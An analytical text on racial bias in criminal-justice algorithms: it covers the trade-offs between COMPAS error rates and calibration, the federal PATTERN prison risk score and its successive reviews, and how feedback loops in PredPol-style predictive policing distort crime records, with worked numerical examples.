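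A court can also choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate, while keeping the PPVs equal, would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. The score would then label most of the Black defendants whom police later arrested as low risk. A court that lets the PPVs differ has many more options. For example, false positive rates of 30% and false negative rates of 40% in both groups would produce PPVs of about 68% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Courts could move towards this result by setting a different threshold for each race, but using race explicitly would probably violate the US Constitution.

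Adding more measures of fairness doesn't remove the need to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a score is fair. It also shows that the further apart the groups' base rates are, the more fairness a developer must give up to keep the same predictive signal.

The choice matters because a flag can change what happens to a person. Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who are not rearrested, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. If the range were twelve months, Broward's rates would give Black defendants who were not rearrested an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. Among defendants who were rearrested,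 the difference would be 2.4 months. Real judges don't follow the score so mechanically. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, 2024) found that the use of COMPAS in Broward County had reduced confinement in every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups.

### Whether base rates explain the gap

Defenders of COMPAS argue that the gap in false positive rates mainly reflects the difference in base rates. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, more Black defendants have high scores partly because more of them have earlier arrests, which predict later ones well. On this view, the gap is weak evidence of how the score treats any individual.

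The worked example supports this argument. In the group with the 51% base rate, the court wrongly flags 221 of the 490 people who are not rearrested. Suppose police now arrest 300 more people from this group for trivial reasons, and that all 300 receive low scores and are not rearrested. The false positive rate falls to 221 out of 790, or 28%, the same as in the other group. The extra arrests have closed the gap without changing the score or correcting any of the 221 wrongful flags.

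Differences in defendants' recorded characteristics explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7. The remaining gap does not prove bias, because people who match on those four characteristics may still have different chances of rearrest.

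The argument from base rates also assumes that the recorded rates are about right. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. As in the earlier example of unequal detection, arrest records can't show whether police catch offenders in one group more often.

The possible error is large. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups really reoffend, but police catch 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County. If the score flags 65% of reoffenders whether or not police catch them, the flags in the earlier table give actual false positive rates of 41% and 8%. The actual PPVs are 71% and 92%, although the recorded PPV is 60% for both groups. A court that checked only the records would conclude that a flag was equally reliable in both groups, even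 though people who did not reoffend were five times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

This is an extreme case, and nobody knows how close it is to the truth. For drug offences, surveys provide some evidence. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people account for 29% of US drug arrests and 12.5% of illegal drug users. They say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate overall. But without reliable data on who commits crimes, this doesn't establish that the true rates are equal.

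The base rates in ProPublica's files are also too high for a simpler reason. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Matias Barenstein, who found that ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not been rearrested. This left too many rearrested people in the data, which also makes the PPVs too high. It does not affect the false positive rates, because these are calculated only among people who were not rearrested.

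### Equal scores and later arrests

Even when reoffending is measured by arrests, Black and white defendants with low scores reoffended at somewhat different rates. In ProPublica's table, police rearrested 35% of low-scoring Black defendants and 29% of low-scoring white defendants. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, studied how this difference develops over time.

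They followed 8,690 defendants from Broward County for up to 39 months after their first release and compared Black and white defendants in the same risk category. Their main test, the log-rank test, compares the number of arrests in each group with the number expected if both groups faced the same chance of arrest at every moment. To set the significance threshold, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and recorded the largest difference that arose by chance at any point in the follow-up.

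The difference met this threshold only in the low-risk category, where it became detectable after about nine months. At its widest, the difference was 6.5 percentage points, with Black defendants more likely to have been rearrested. The result held when the researchers compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, and when they moved a random tenth of defendants between categories in the direction that would weaken it.

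The sample was large enough to show a difference only from nine months onward, so the real difference may have begun earlier. A gap may also exist in the other categories, which had fewer people. Among medium-risk defendants, police rearrested 36% of Black people and 32% of white people during the follow-up, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Han and colleagues interpret the result with a causal model. They assume that race has no direct effect on when someone reoffends once the risk category and the person's circumstances are fixed. Any racial difference within a category must then come from circumstances that the category doesn't capture, such as housing, work or support after release. They reject the hypothesis that circumstances have no direct effect on the time to rearrest once the risk category is fixed. With only three categories, few people would have believed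 that hypothesis, so the size of the gap is more informative than the rejection. Their data also can't separate the effects of hardship from those of policing. Black defendants with low scores may have reoffended more, or police may have watched them more closely. Recalibrating the score to remove the gap would raise Black defendants' scores in either case.

### How well COMPAS predicts

A better predictor would narrow the conflict, so it matters how much courts gain from a proprietary score with 137 inputs. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) by asking people recruited online to predict whether Broward defendants would be rearrested within two years. Each participant read short descriptions that gave a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, but not race.

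A typical participant was right about 63% of the time. A majority vote among the people who had judged the same defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple statistical model using only age and number of earlier convictions also reached 67%. The participants' errors also differed by race. They wrongly predicted rearrest for 37% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and 27% of the white defendants who were not, although nobody had told them any defendant's race.

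The experiment is good evidence that the extra inputs add little in Broward County, but weaker evidence that courts could replace models with untrained people. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Nearly half of the defendants were rearrested, and in a later replication, models did better than people when rearrest was less common.

Violent crime, which worries courts most, is much less common and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people flagged as likely to commit a violent offence were arrested for one within two years. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows how strongly the share of correct flags depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of defendants arrested for violence. In its analysis, defendants who were later arrested for violence were 4.3 times as likely to have been flagged as those who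 were not. With a base rate of 17.3%, 47% of flags were correct. At 3%, which is typical of violent rearrest before trial, only 12% of the same score's flags would be correct, and a court would have to detain between eight and nine flagged people to prevent one offence.

### Whether removing the gap costs accuracy

Many researchers argue that making a score fairer makes it less accurate, and so less safe for the public. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenge this in three steps, using a larger set of 60,789 COMPAS records.

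They first estimate how much race affects the score. One method gives some defendants more weight so that the Black and non-Black groups have similar recorded characteristics. Another pairs each Black defendant with a similar non-Black defendant. A third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to compare similar people. The results suggest that being Black raises the risk score by 12% to 19%.

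All three methods assume that people who are alike on the recorded characteristics differ in no other way that affects their scores, so agreement between the methods does not test this assumption. According to the article, the analysis controls for criminal history, but its list of variables, which includes sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, has no measure of earlier arrests or convictions. Since earlier offences strongly affect COMPAS scores, some of the estimated effect of race may be an effect of criminal records.

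Adding those records would not solve the problem. If police arrest Black people more readily, a person's record is partly a result of their race. Controlling for the record would then hide some of the bias, while leaving it out mixes the effects of biased policing with any real differences in behaviour. The 12% to 19% range is better read as a gap between people with similar recorded characteristics than as a measure of race's effect on the score.

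The second step tests whether a model makes the bias worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression to predict whether a person's COMPAS score was high, using the same kind of formula described earlier for predicting rearrest. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

The label here is the COMPAS score, so the result shows that a copy of COMPAS can be more unequal than COMPAS. It does not establish the article's claim that COMPAS is more unequal than the arrest records behind it. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can by itself make the copy more unequal. If 60% of one group and 30% of another had high scores, a model given only each person's group would be most accurate if it predicted "high" for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

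In the third step, the researchers searched for models that met a fairness constraint. They tried demographic parity, which requires equal shares of each group to be rated high risk, and equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. As expected, the constrained models generally matched the COMPAS scores less closely. The researchers then compared the predictions with actual rearrests for 1,244 people. Their published counts give these results, with each search starting from its own unconstrained model:

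| Model | Rated high risk (Black / others) | Correct about rearrest (Black / others) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, first search | 35% / 13% | 73% / 76% |
| Demographic parity | 2% / 1% | 59% / 72% |
| Unconstrained, second search | 48% / 22% | 75% / 78% |
| Equalized odds | 25% / 10% | 74% / 78% |

The demographic parity model achieved equality by rating about 98% of each group low risk. A court could get almost the same result by not using a score. Accuracy fell sharply for Black defendants, and the model gave low-risk ratings to 250 of the 262 whom police later arrested.

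The equalized odds model supports the researchers' case much better. It was almost as accurate about rearrest as the unconstrained model, and among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for others. But among people who were rearrested, the share wrongly rated low risk rose from 24% to 51% for Black defendants and from 50% to 72% for others. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a court that considered a missed offence worse than a needless detention would still consider this model worse. Some of the improvement came from flagging about half as many people, which a higher threshold would do without any fairness constraint.

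Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly argue that accuracy in predicting rearrest is the wrong standard. If arrest records exaggerate Black defendants' risk, a constraint that lowers their scores could make predictions of actual crime more accurate even as predictions of arrest get worse. This reasoning is sound and applies to any score with a biased label. But the researchers acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and their data include no measure of crime other than arrests that would show how large the correction should be.

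## PATTERN, a federal prison score reviewed repeatedly and still biased

To test COMPAS, journalists had to obtain the scores under open-records laws and match them to court files. For federal prisons, by contrast, the First Step Act of 2018 ordered the Justice Department to build a risk score, review it every year and publish the results. The department must also ensure that any disparities it finds are "reduced to the greatest extent possible".

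The Federal Bureau of Prisons began using the PATTERN score (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) in January 2020. Its formula is public. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired the criminologists Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to review it and published four reviews between January 2021 and August 2024. The reviews led to several corrections, but in the latest review the gap between Black and white prisoners was wider than before.

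### How the points add up

PATTERN has four scales, a general one and a violent one for each sex. The general scale predicts whether a person will reoffend within three years of release, which it defines as a new arrest or a return to federal prison. Drunk driving is the only traffic offence that counts. The violent scale predicts whether the person will be arrested for a violent offence in the same period.

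The bureau's software takes each person's details from prison records and adds up points. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) gives these values for the men's general scale:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 if over 60, rising to 35 if under 26 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 |
| Misconduct in prison (three items) | 0 to 9 |
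| Past escapes | 0 to 9 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 |
| Current violent offence | 5 |
| Sex offence | 2 |
| Refusing to pay restitution or family support | 2 |
| Programmes completed | 0 to −12 |
| Drug treatment | −2 or −4 if completed, −6 if not needed |
| Education | 0 to −2 |
| Work programmes completed | 0 to −2 |

Age and criminal history account for 75 of the 109 points a man can score. A total of 5 or less is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and 55 or more is high.

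For example, a 28-year-old man serving time for a non-violent offence might have a high-school diploma, an untreated drug problem and a criminal history in the third of six bands. He would get 28 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history, and lose 2 for his diploma. His total of 42 would put him at medium risk. Completing one programme would take off 3 points, and turning 30 would take off 7. Either would bring him down to low risk.

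A prisoner's risk level affects how soon he can leave. Prisoners whose offences don't disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes or activities. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments in a row earn 15, which adds up to 60 more days of credit over 360 days of participation. The credits count towards an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release, but the Act generally requires a minimum or low risk level before a prisoner can use them.

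The bureau assigns each person the higher of their risk levels on the two scales. A man who is low risk on the violent scale and medium risk on the general scale is treated as medium risk.

### Different outcomes at the same score

The August 2024 review covered 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. They all left before the bureau began using PATTERN, so Hester and Labrecque used their records to calculate the scores they would have had. The scales ranked people fairly well, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776.

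The two criminologists then looked for differential prediction, which occurs when people in different groups have the same score but reoffend at different rates. This is a failure of calibration. Their test was a logistic regression that predicts reoffending from the score and the person's racial or ethnic group:

log-odds of reoffending = *a* + *b* × score + *c*

Here *c* is zero for white people and takes a separate value for each other group. If the score means the same thing for everyone, every *c* is close to zero. To make the results easier to read, Hester and Labrecque converted each *c* into an average difference in the chance of reoffending between that group and white people with the same scores. In percentage points, the differences were:

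| | Men, general scale | Women, general scale | Men, violent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* |

\* Not statistically significant.

A negative number means the group reoffended less often than its scores implied, compared with white people, so the scale overstated its risk. The general scales overstated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people and understated it for Native Americans. The men's violent scale understated risk for Black men. The two errors don't cancel out, because the bureau uses the higher of the two risk levels. A Black man whom the general scale wrongly places at medium risk stays there even if his violent score is too low.

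The averages understate the problem near the threshold. For Black men, the odds of reoffending were 0.71 times those of white men with the same score. At a score where a white man has a 50% chance of reoffending, a Black man has about a 42% chance. The gap is smaller at very high or very low scores. An earlier group of women shows the same pattern. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reported that at the score then dividing low from medium risk, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

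In the 2021 analysis of the men's general scale, each extra point was associated with about 6% higher odds of reoffending. At that rate, Black men's scores in the 2024 review were about six points too high relative to white men's. Completing two or three programmes can lower a man's score by the same amount.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

The review also gives the counts needed to calculate error rates, if we treat a rating of medium or high risk as a flag. On the general scale, 2,994 of the 7,373 Black men who did not reoffend had been flagged, compared with 1,172 of the 6,175 white men who did not reoffend.

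| General scale | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 43% | 27% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% | 13% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 37% | 57% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 66% | 72% | 54% | 63% |

A PATTERN flag was less reliable for Black men than for white men, and among men who did not reoffend, Black men were twice as likely as white men to get one. Northpointe could answer ProPublica by pointing out that a COMPAS flag meant much the same for Black and white defendants, but that defence doesn't work for PATTERN. When base rates differ, a score generally can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates, but PATTERN has neither property.

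The figures for women are particularly hard to defend, because different base rates can't explain them. Black women reoffended less than white women and still had a slightly higher false positive rate. The two groups' average scores were almost identical, at 20.5 and 20.3.

### Why the gap for Black men grew

For releases in 2014 and 2015, the gap for Black men was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. It then rose to 2.1 points for releases in 2016, 3.0 in 2017, 5.0 in 2018 and 6.6 in 2019.

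One possible reason is that PATTERN's weights are out of date. They come from people released between 2009 and 2013, when a given record may have implied a different risk. In the published counts, the recorded reoffending rate fell from 55% among Black men released in 2014–15 to 50% among those released in 2019, while the rate among white men rose from 40% to 43%. Refitting the scale to newer data might therefore shrink the gap for men. It would be less likely to help Black women, whose gap was already 5.8 points in the 2014–15 releases. The National Institute of Justice likewise concluded that changes in arrest rates could not fully explain the women's results.

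The error for Native Americans may have a different source. According to the National Institute of Justice, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national police network until recently. A person whose arrests are missing has a shorter recorded criminal history and so a lower score. Some arrests after release may also be missing, which would mean the scale understates Native Americans' risk by even more than the reviews found. In the 2024 review, 53% of Native American men rated minimum or low risk reoffended.

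### Fixing mistakes in the first version

The department first tried to reduce racial disparities before the bureau scored anyone. After public comments on a 2019 draft, it dropped two items that people believed made disparities worse: age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence.

Hester and Labrecque then found that the developers had made errors in preparing the data. For example, the developers had counted people who joined a programme as having completed it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme. Correcting the data changed 37 of 60 item weights. About one person in ten moved to a different risk level, and more than 4% crossed the line between low and medium risk.

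Prison staff also made mistakes. They filled in the forms by hand, and when the bureau recalculated the results by computer, more than 20% of people got a different risk level. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

The corrected formula, version 1.3, took effect in 2022. The department itself found that it "neither exacerbated nor solved" the racial bias. This is unsurprising because the developers' mistakes had not caused the bias. When Hester and Labrecque ran the same test on the original data, they found similar gaps. Version 1.3 used better data but kept the old fitting method and label.

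### Moving the thresholds

In April 2022, the Attorney General raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on the two general scales. The cutoff for women rose from 35 to 39. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the change was meant to let more people earn the extra credits and to reduce racial disparities in who could earn them.

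The reviews include results for men released in 2017 under the old thresholds and for men released in 2018 under the new ones:

| Men, general scale | Old thresholds, 2017 releases | New thresholds, 2018 releases |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black men | 50% | 39% |
| False positive rate, white men | 24% | 19% |
| False negative rate, Black men | 14% | 22% |
| False negative rate, white men | 28% | 38% |

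These are different groups of people, so the comparison is approximate. It suggests that the change kept about 11 in every 100 Black men who would not have reoffended, and 5 in every 100 such white men, from being flagged. This benefit narrowed the gap from about 25 points to 20, but PATTERN also failed to flag more of the men who did reoffend. Black men who did not reoffend were still about twice as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts.

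Moving a threshold can't correct differential prediction, because it doesn't change anyone's score. Before and after the change, a Black man with 42 points was less likely to reoffend than a white man with the same score. The department acknowledged this when it announced the new thresholds.

### Why adjusting the items failed

Hester and Labrecque had already tried changing the scores. They found the item that contributed most to differential prediction, adjusted its points, reran the analysis and moved on to the next item. The method reduced bias in some comparisons, but the National Institute of Justice reported that it was not viable for all five racial and ethnic groups.

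Among men released in 2019, Black men had an average general score of 42.8 and Native American men had 45.6, yet 50% of the Black men reoffended compared with 72% of the Native American men. Reducing the points for criminal history would lower the scores of many Black men, which are too high, but also those of many Native American men, which are already too low. A single list of points can correct both errors only if some item separates the two groups in the right way.

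### Reconviction as a replacement label

At meetings in September 2022, outside experts and advocates urged the department to consider a narrower definition of reoffending, such as one based on convictions instead of arrests. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, argued in a public comment that debates about PATTERN's fairness could not be settled until the department dealt with problems such as the tool's definition of reoffending and its choice of inputs.

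In September 2023, the bureau announced a partnership with a data-science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a measure of reconviction. The August 2024 review said this might reduce some of the differential prediction, but did not say when the data might be ready.

A conviction is better evidence of a crime than an arrest, because a court has to accept a guilty plea or find the charge proved. But courts can convict only people the police have caught. In the earlier example of unequal detection, two groups each include 200 offenders, and police catch 100 in the first group and 50 in the second. Suppose police also arrest 40 innocent people in the first group and 10 in the second, so the arrest records show 140 and 60. If courts clear all the innocent people and convict 60% of the offenders who were caught, the conviction records show 60 and 30. Using convictions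 instead of arrests removes the false arrests, but the first group still looks twice as risky as the second.

Prosecutors and courts can also add bias. If they convicted 70% of the arrested offenders in the first group and 50% in the second, conviction records would show 70 and 25, a wider ratio than in the arrest records. This could happen if prosecutors dropped charges more readily for the second group, or if defendants in the first were less able to afford a good lawyer and more often pleaded guilty. Convictions also take time, so a three-year follow-up would miss some offences that appear in arrest records.

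Changing the label to reconviction would be a less certain improvement than replacing cost with a measure of illness was in the hospital score. Someone would have to compare reconvictions with evidence from outside the justice system, such as surveys of offending, to know whether the change had reduced the bias or moved it.

The reviews measure PATTERN's errors against arrests and returns to prison, so the choice of label also affects how to read them. PATTERN overstates Black men's risk of actual crime by more than 6.6 points if police are quicker to arrest Black men than white men for the same conduct, and by less if police miss more offences by Black men.

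### A penalty for unequal calibration

Greg Ridgeway, a statistician and criminologist, joined the review team in 2023. In November 2025, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque presented *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* at a conference. The paper describes a way to build calibration into the fitting procedure, instead of fitting the most accurate score first and testing it for bias afterwards.

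The new method looks for the item weights, *β*, that minimise

−2 Σ [*yᵢsᵢ* − log(1 + e^*sᵢ*)] + *λF*(*β*)

The first part is the usual error measure for logistic regression, where *sᵢ* is the weighted sum of person *i*'s items and *yᵢ* is 1 if that person was rearrested and 0 otherwise. The second part is the penalty. To calculate *F*, the computer fits a second regression that predicts rearrest from the scores a set of weights produces, allowing different curves for Black and white people. *F* is a standard statistic for testing whether the two curves differ, and it is near zero when Black and white people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate.

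*λ* sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for better calibration. At zero, the method is ordinary logistic regression. As *λ* rises, the method moves away from weights that predict well overall but leave a gap between the groups. The formula in the presentation has terms for only one racial comparison, so covering all of PATTERN's groups would require more terms.

Without other constraints, the procedure might close the gap in absurd ways, such as by subtracting points for a more serious criminal history. Hester and colleagues therefore required weights that raise the risk score for a more serious record and lower it for more participation in rehabilitation programmes, so that prisoners still have a reason to take part.

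Hester and colleagues reported that the method improved calibration and reduced accuracy only slightly. Overall AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77, so the score would misrank about one more pair in every hundred. It fell by 0.01 for Black and white people and by 0.02 for Hispanic people, and did not change for Native American or Asian people.

They also warned that forcing perfect calibration would produce a model that predicts the same rearrest rate for everyone, which they called perfectly fair but useless. Such a model would not be calibrated by their own definition, because if every man released in 2019 had the same score, 50% of the Black men and 43% of the white men with that score would have reoffended. A useful score has to reflect whatever real differences in risk contribute to those rates, so improving calibration does not always make predictions worse.

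Earlier work on medical models was less encouraging. Pfohl (2020) found in a large study that fairness penalties made clinical models less accurate and introduced differences in calibration between groups. Those penalties targeted other kinds of equality between groups, whereas the one for PATTERN targets calibration directly. But Pfohl also concluded that a fairness penalty can't correct errors in how the outcome was measured, which applies to both kinds of penalty. A PATTERN score refitted in this way would be better calibrated to arrests, but it would still reflect any bias in those arrests.

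### What the law allows

The most direct remedy would be for the bureau to give each racial group its own scale, as it already does for men and women. The National Institute of Justice expected that separate scales would probably be more accurate and better calibrated, but warned that they would raise equal protection concerns under the Constitution. Courts allow the government to treat people differently by race only when this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a stricter test than the one they apply to sex. The agency cited legal scholars who consider race-based risk scores difficult but not impossible to defend.

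Leaving race out of a score does not remove every legal concern. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, distinguish the direct effect of using race from the effects of proxy features such as criminal history. Both can produce disparities many people regard as discriminatory. PATTERN has no race item, but criminal history alone can add 40 points to a man's score, and 33% of white men in the 2019 releases were in the lowest criminal-history band, compared with 12% of Black men.

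The penalty method falls between these two approaches. It uses race to choose the weights, but afterwards two men with the same record get the same score whatever their race. The department could argue that the method carries out Congress's instruction to reduce disparities. An opponent could reply that the government chose the weights because of their effects on racial groups. It is uncertain how a court would rule.

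### No published review since August 2024

There is no public sign that the department has adopted the penalty method or finished the reconviction measure. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to run its First Step Act work, including calculating time credits. The announcement did not mention PATTERN or racial disparities.

The yearly reviews also appear to have stopped. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no review of PATTERN after August 2024, and none seems to have come out by December 2026. It also listed no First Step Act report from the Attorney General to Congress after June 2024. According to the Department of Justice's June 2024 report, the Act required the first such report after two years and then one every year for five years.

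The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020. Some of them would have been the first people released after the bureau scored them with PATTERN and gave them credits based on the result. The National Institute of Justice expected the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 to complicate the findings, since both may have changed whom police arrested. Without that review, the published evidence covers only people released by September 2019, about four months before the bureau started using the score.

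## Predictive policing and records that depend on where police look

Software that tells police where to patrol affects the crime records it relies on, because officers record more crime in the places they visit and those records go into the next forecast. PATTERN, by contrast, could not have affected the arrests counted in its published reviews.

PredPol was one of the first such products in the United States and reportedly one of the most widely used. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived it from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023.

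### What PredPol predicted

PredPol gave each police shift a map of boxes, 500 feet on each side, where it expected certain types of crime. Officers were supposed to patrol the boxes when they had time and deter crime by being there. The model used only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company argued that leaving out race removed the risk of civil rights violations.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected crime rate in an area at time *t*:

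rate = *μ* + Σ *θω* e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, the sum covers every earlier incident, and *tᵢ* is the time of each. A new incident immediately raises the forecast by *θω*, and the increase then fades, halving about every seven days if *ω* is 0.1 per day. The formula counts only recorded incidents, so an area where police record more crime gets a higher forecast even if the actual amount of crime is no higher.

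Some crime records come from residents' reports, and others come from officers who discover an offence on patrol. Records of drug crimes depend heavily on where officers look, so the company advised departments not to forecast these crimes. Some did anyway, and The Markup found nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey.

Many officers paid little attention to the forecasts. Los Angeles's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the forecast locations, though they sometimes stayed more than an hour. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the forecasts on to individual officers.

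### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of actual drug use. They made this estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

Drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland.

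Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups.

In this first simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not change the number of crimes police found. In a second, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and for the rest of the city then kept growing.

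One objection to the study is that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the records concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or social settings. Mapping drug users by home address is still imprecise, but the error would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold difference.

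PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crimes. Its chief executive said police could enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Oakland study is therefore good evidence of what happens when a department uses drug records but weaker evidence about forecasts of burglary or car theft.

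### How a small difference grows

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 incidents in A and 10 in B, perhaps by chance. The department has one patrol, and each morning the software sends it to the district with more recorded incidents.

On the first day, the patrol goes to A and logs one incident, so A has 12 recorded incidents and B has 10. The next morning A is further ahead, so the patrol returns and logs another. Nobody visits B, so its count stays at 10. After 30 days, A's count is 41 and its share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 80%, although the districts still have equal crime.

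Retraining the model on new data doesn't fix the error, because all 30 new incidents come from A. If the developer threw out the old records and used only the past month, the counts would be 30 for A and 0 for B. The software would appear to work, since it predicted crime in A every day and police found crime there every day. To discover the mistake, the department would need to know what a patrol would have found in B.

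### An urn model of patrols

Few departments would send every patrol to one district. Ensign and colleagues therefore studied software that chooses districts at random, in proportion to their recorded crime. They represented the records as an urn containing one ball for each incident, with a different colour for each district. Each day, someone draws a ball, and a patrol goes to the matching district. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the patrol discovers an incident.

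When the districts have equal crime, A's share of the balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at 50%. Its final value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting from 11 and 10, A's share has roughly a one-in-three chance of ending up below 42% or above 63%. More patrols don't correct this, because early luck affects where later patrols go.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering an incident in A and a 10% chance in B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of them to A. But if A's share of the balls is *x*, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

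0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*))

This is always greater than *x* while both districts have balls. For example, when A has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 54.8% of the new ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share keeps rising towards 100%, so B eventually gets almost no patrols.

Residents' reports limit this effect because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues also derive a formula for records that combine reports with officers' discoveries. If both kinds of record have equal weight and match the true crime rates, A would get 53.6% of patrols in the example, close to the correct 52.4%. If A had twice as much crime as B, it would get 73% of patrols instead of the correct 67%. With accurate reports, the feedback loop causes a moderate error rather than a runaway. Victims often report burglary and car theft, so PredPol's forecasts of these crimes are less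 vulnerable than forecasts of drug crime.

Victims' reports are also a biased measure of crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites government surveys which found that victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to police. Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and higher-income victims. These differences can make some neighbourhoods look more dangerous relative to others, even if patrols have no effect on the data.

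### Correcting the records for patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers discover, with a larger share discarded in heavily patrolled districts. If 90% of patrols go to district A and the rest to district B, the department discards 90% of the incidents officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime and one discovery per patrol, 1,000 patrols would produce 900 records in A and 100 in B, and the department would keep 90 from each.

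In general, let *x* be the share of patrols that go to A, and let *λ*_A and *λ*_B be the chances of discovering an incident on a visit to each district. The chance that the next patrol adds a record is then

for A: *x* × *λ*_A × (1 − *x*)

for B: (1 − *x*) × *λ*_B × *x*

Both expressions contain *x*(1 − *x*), so new records accumulate in the ratio of *λ*_A to *λ*_B no matter how the department divides its patrols. The department keeps all of the residents' reports because patrols don't determine where those reports come from.

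The researchers tested this with the Oakland data. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols in the two areas with the most recorded drug crime should go to the busier one. With only officers' discoveries as input, the original urn sent nearly all patrols there, while the corrected urn settled near 56.7%. The researchers also filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm and simulated 300 separate years. Without the filter, the forecasts swung widely and did not settle on the right share. With it, they were still noisy but varied around that share.

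The correction works only if patrols visit every district. In the 30-day example, all patrols go to A, so the rule would discard every new record and the department would learn nothing. The rule also assumes that patrols follow the software's plan, or that the department knows where they went instead. When The Markup asked departments for records of officers' visits to the boxes, only one supplied more than a few days' worth.

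Even with good patrol records, the method recovers only the rate at which officers discover crime, so it can't correct for the unequal detection described earlier.

### Arrests in a randomised trial

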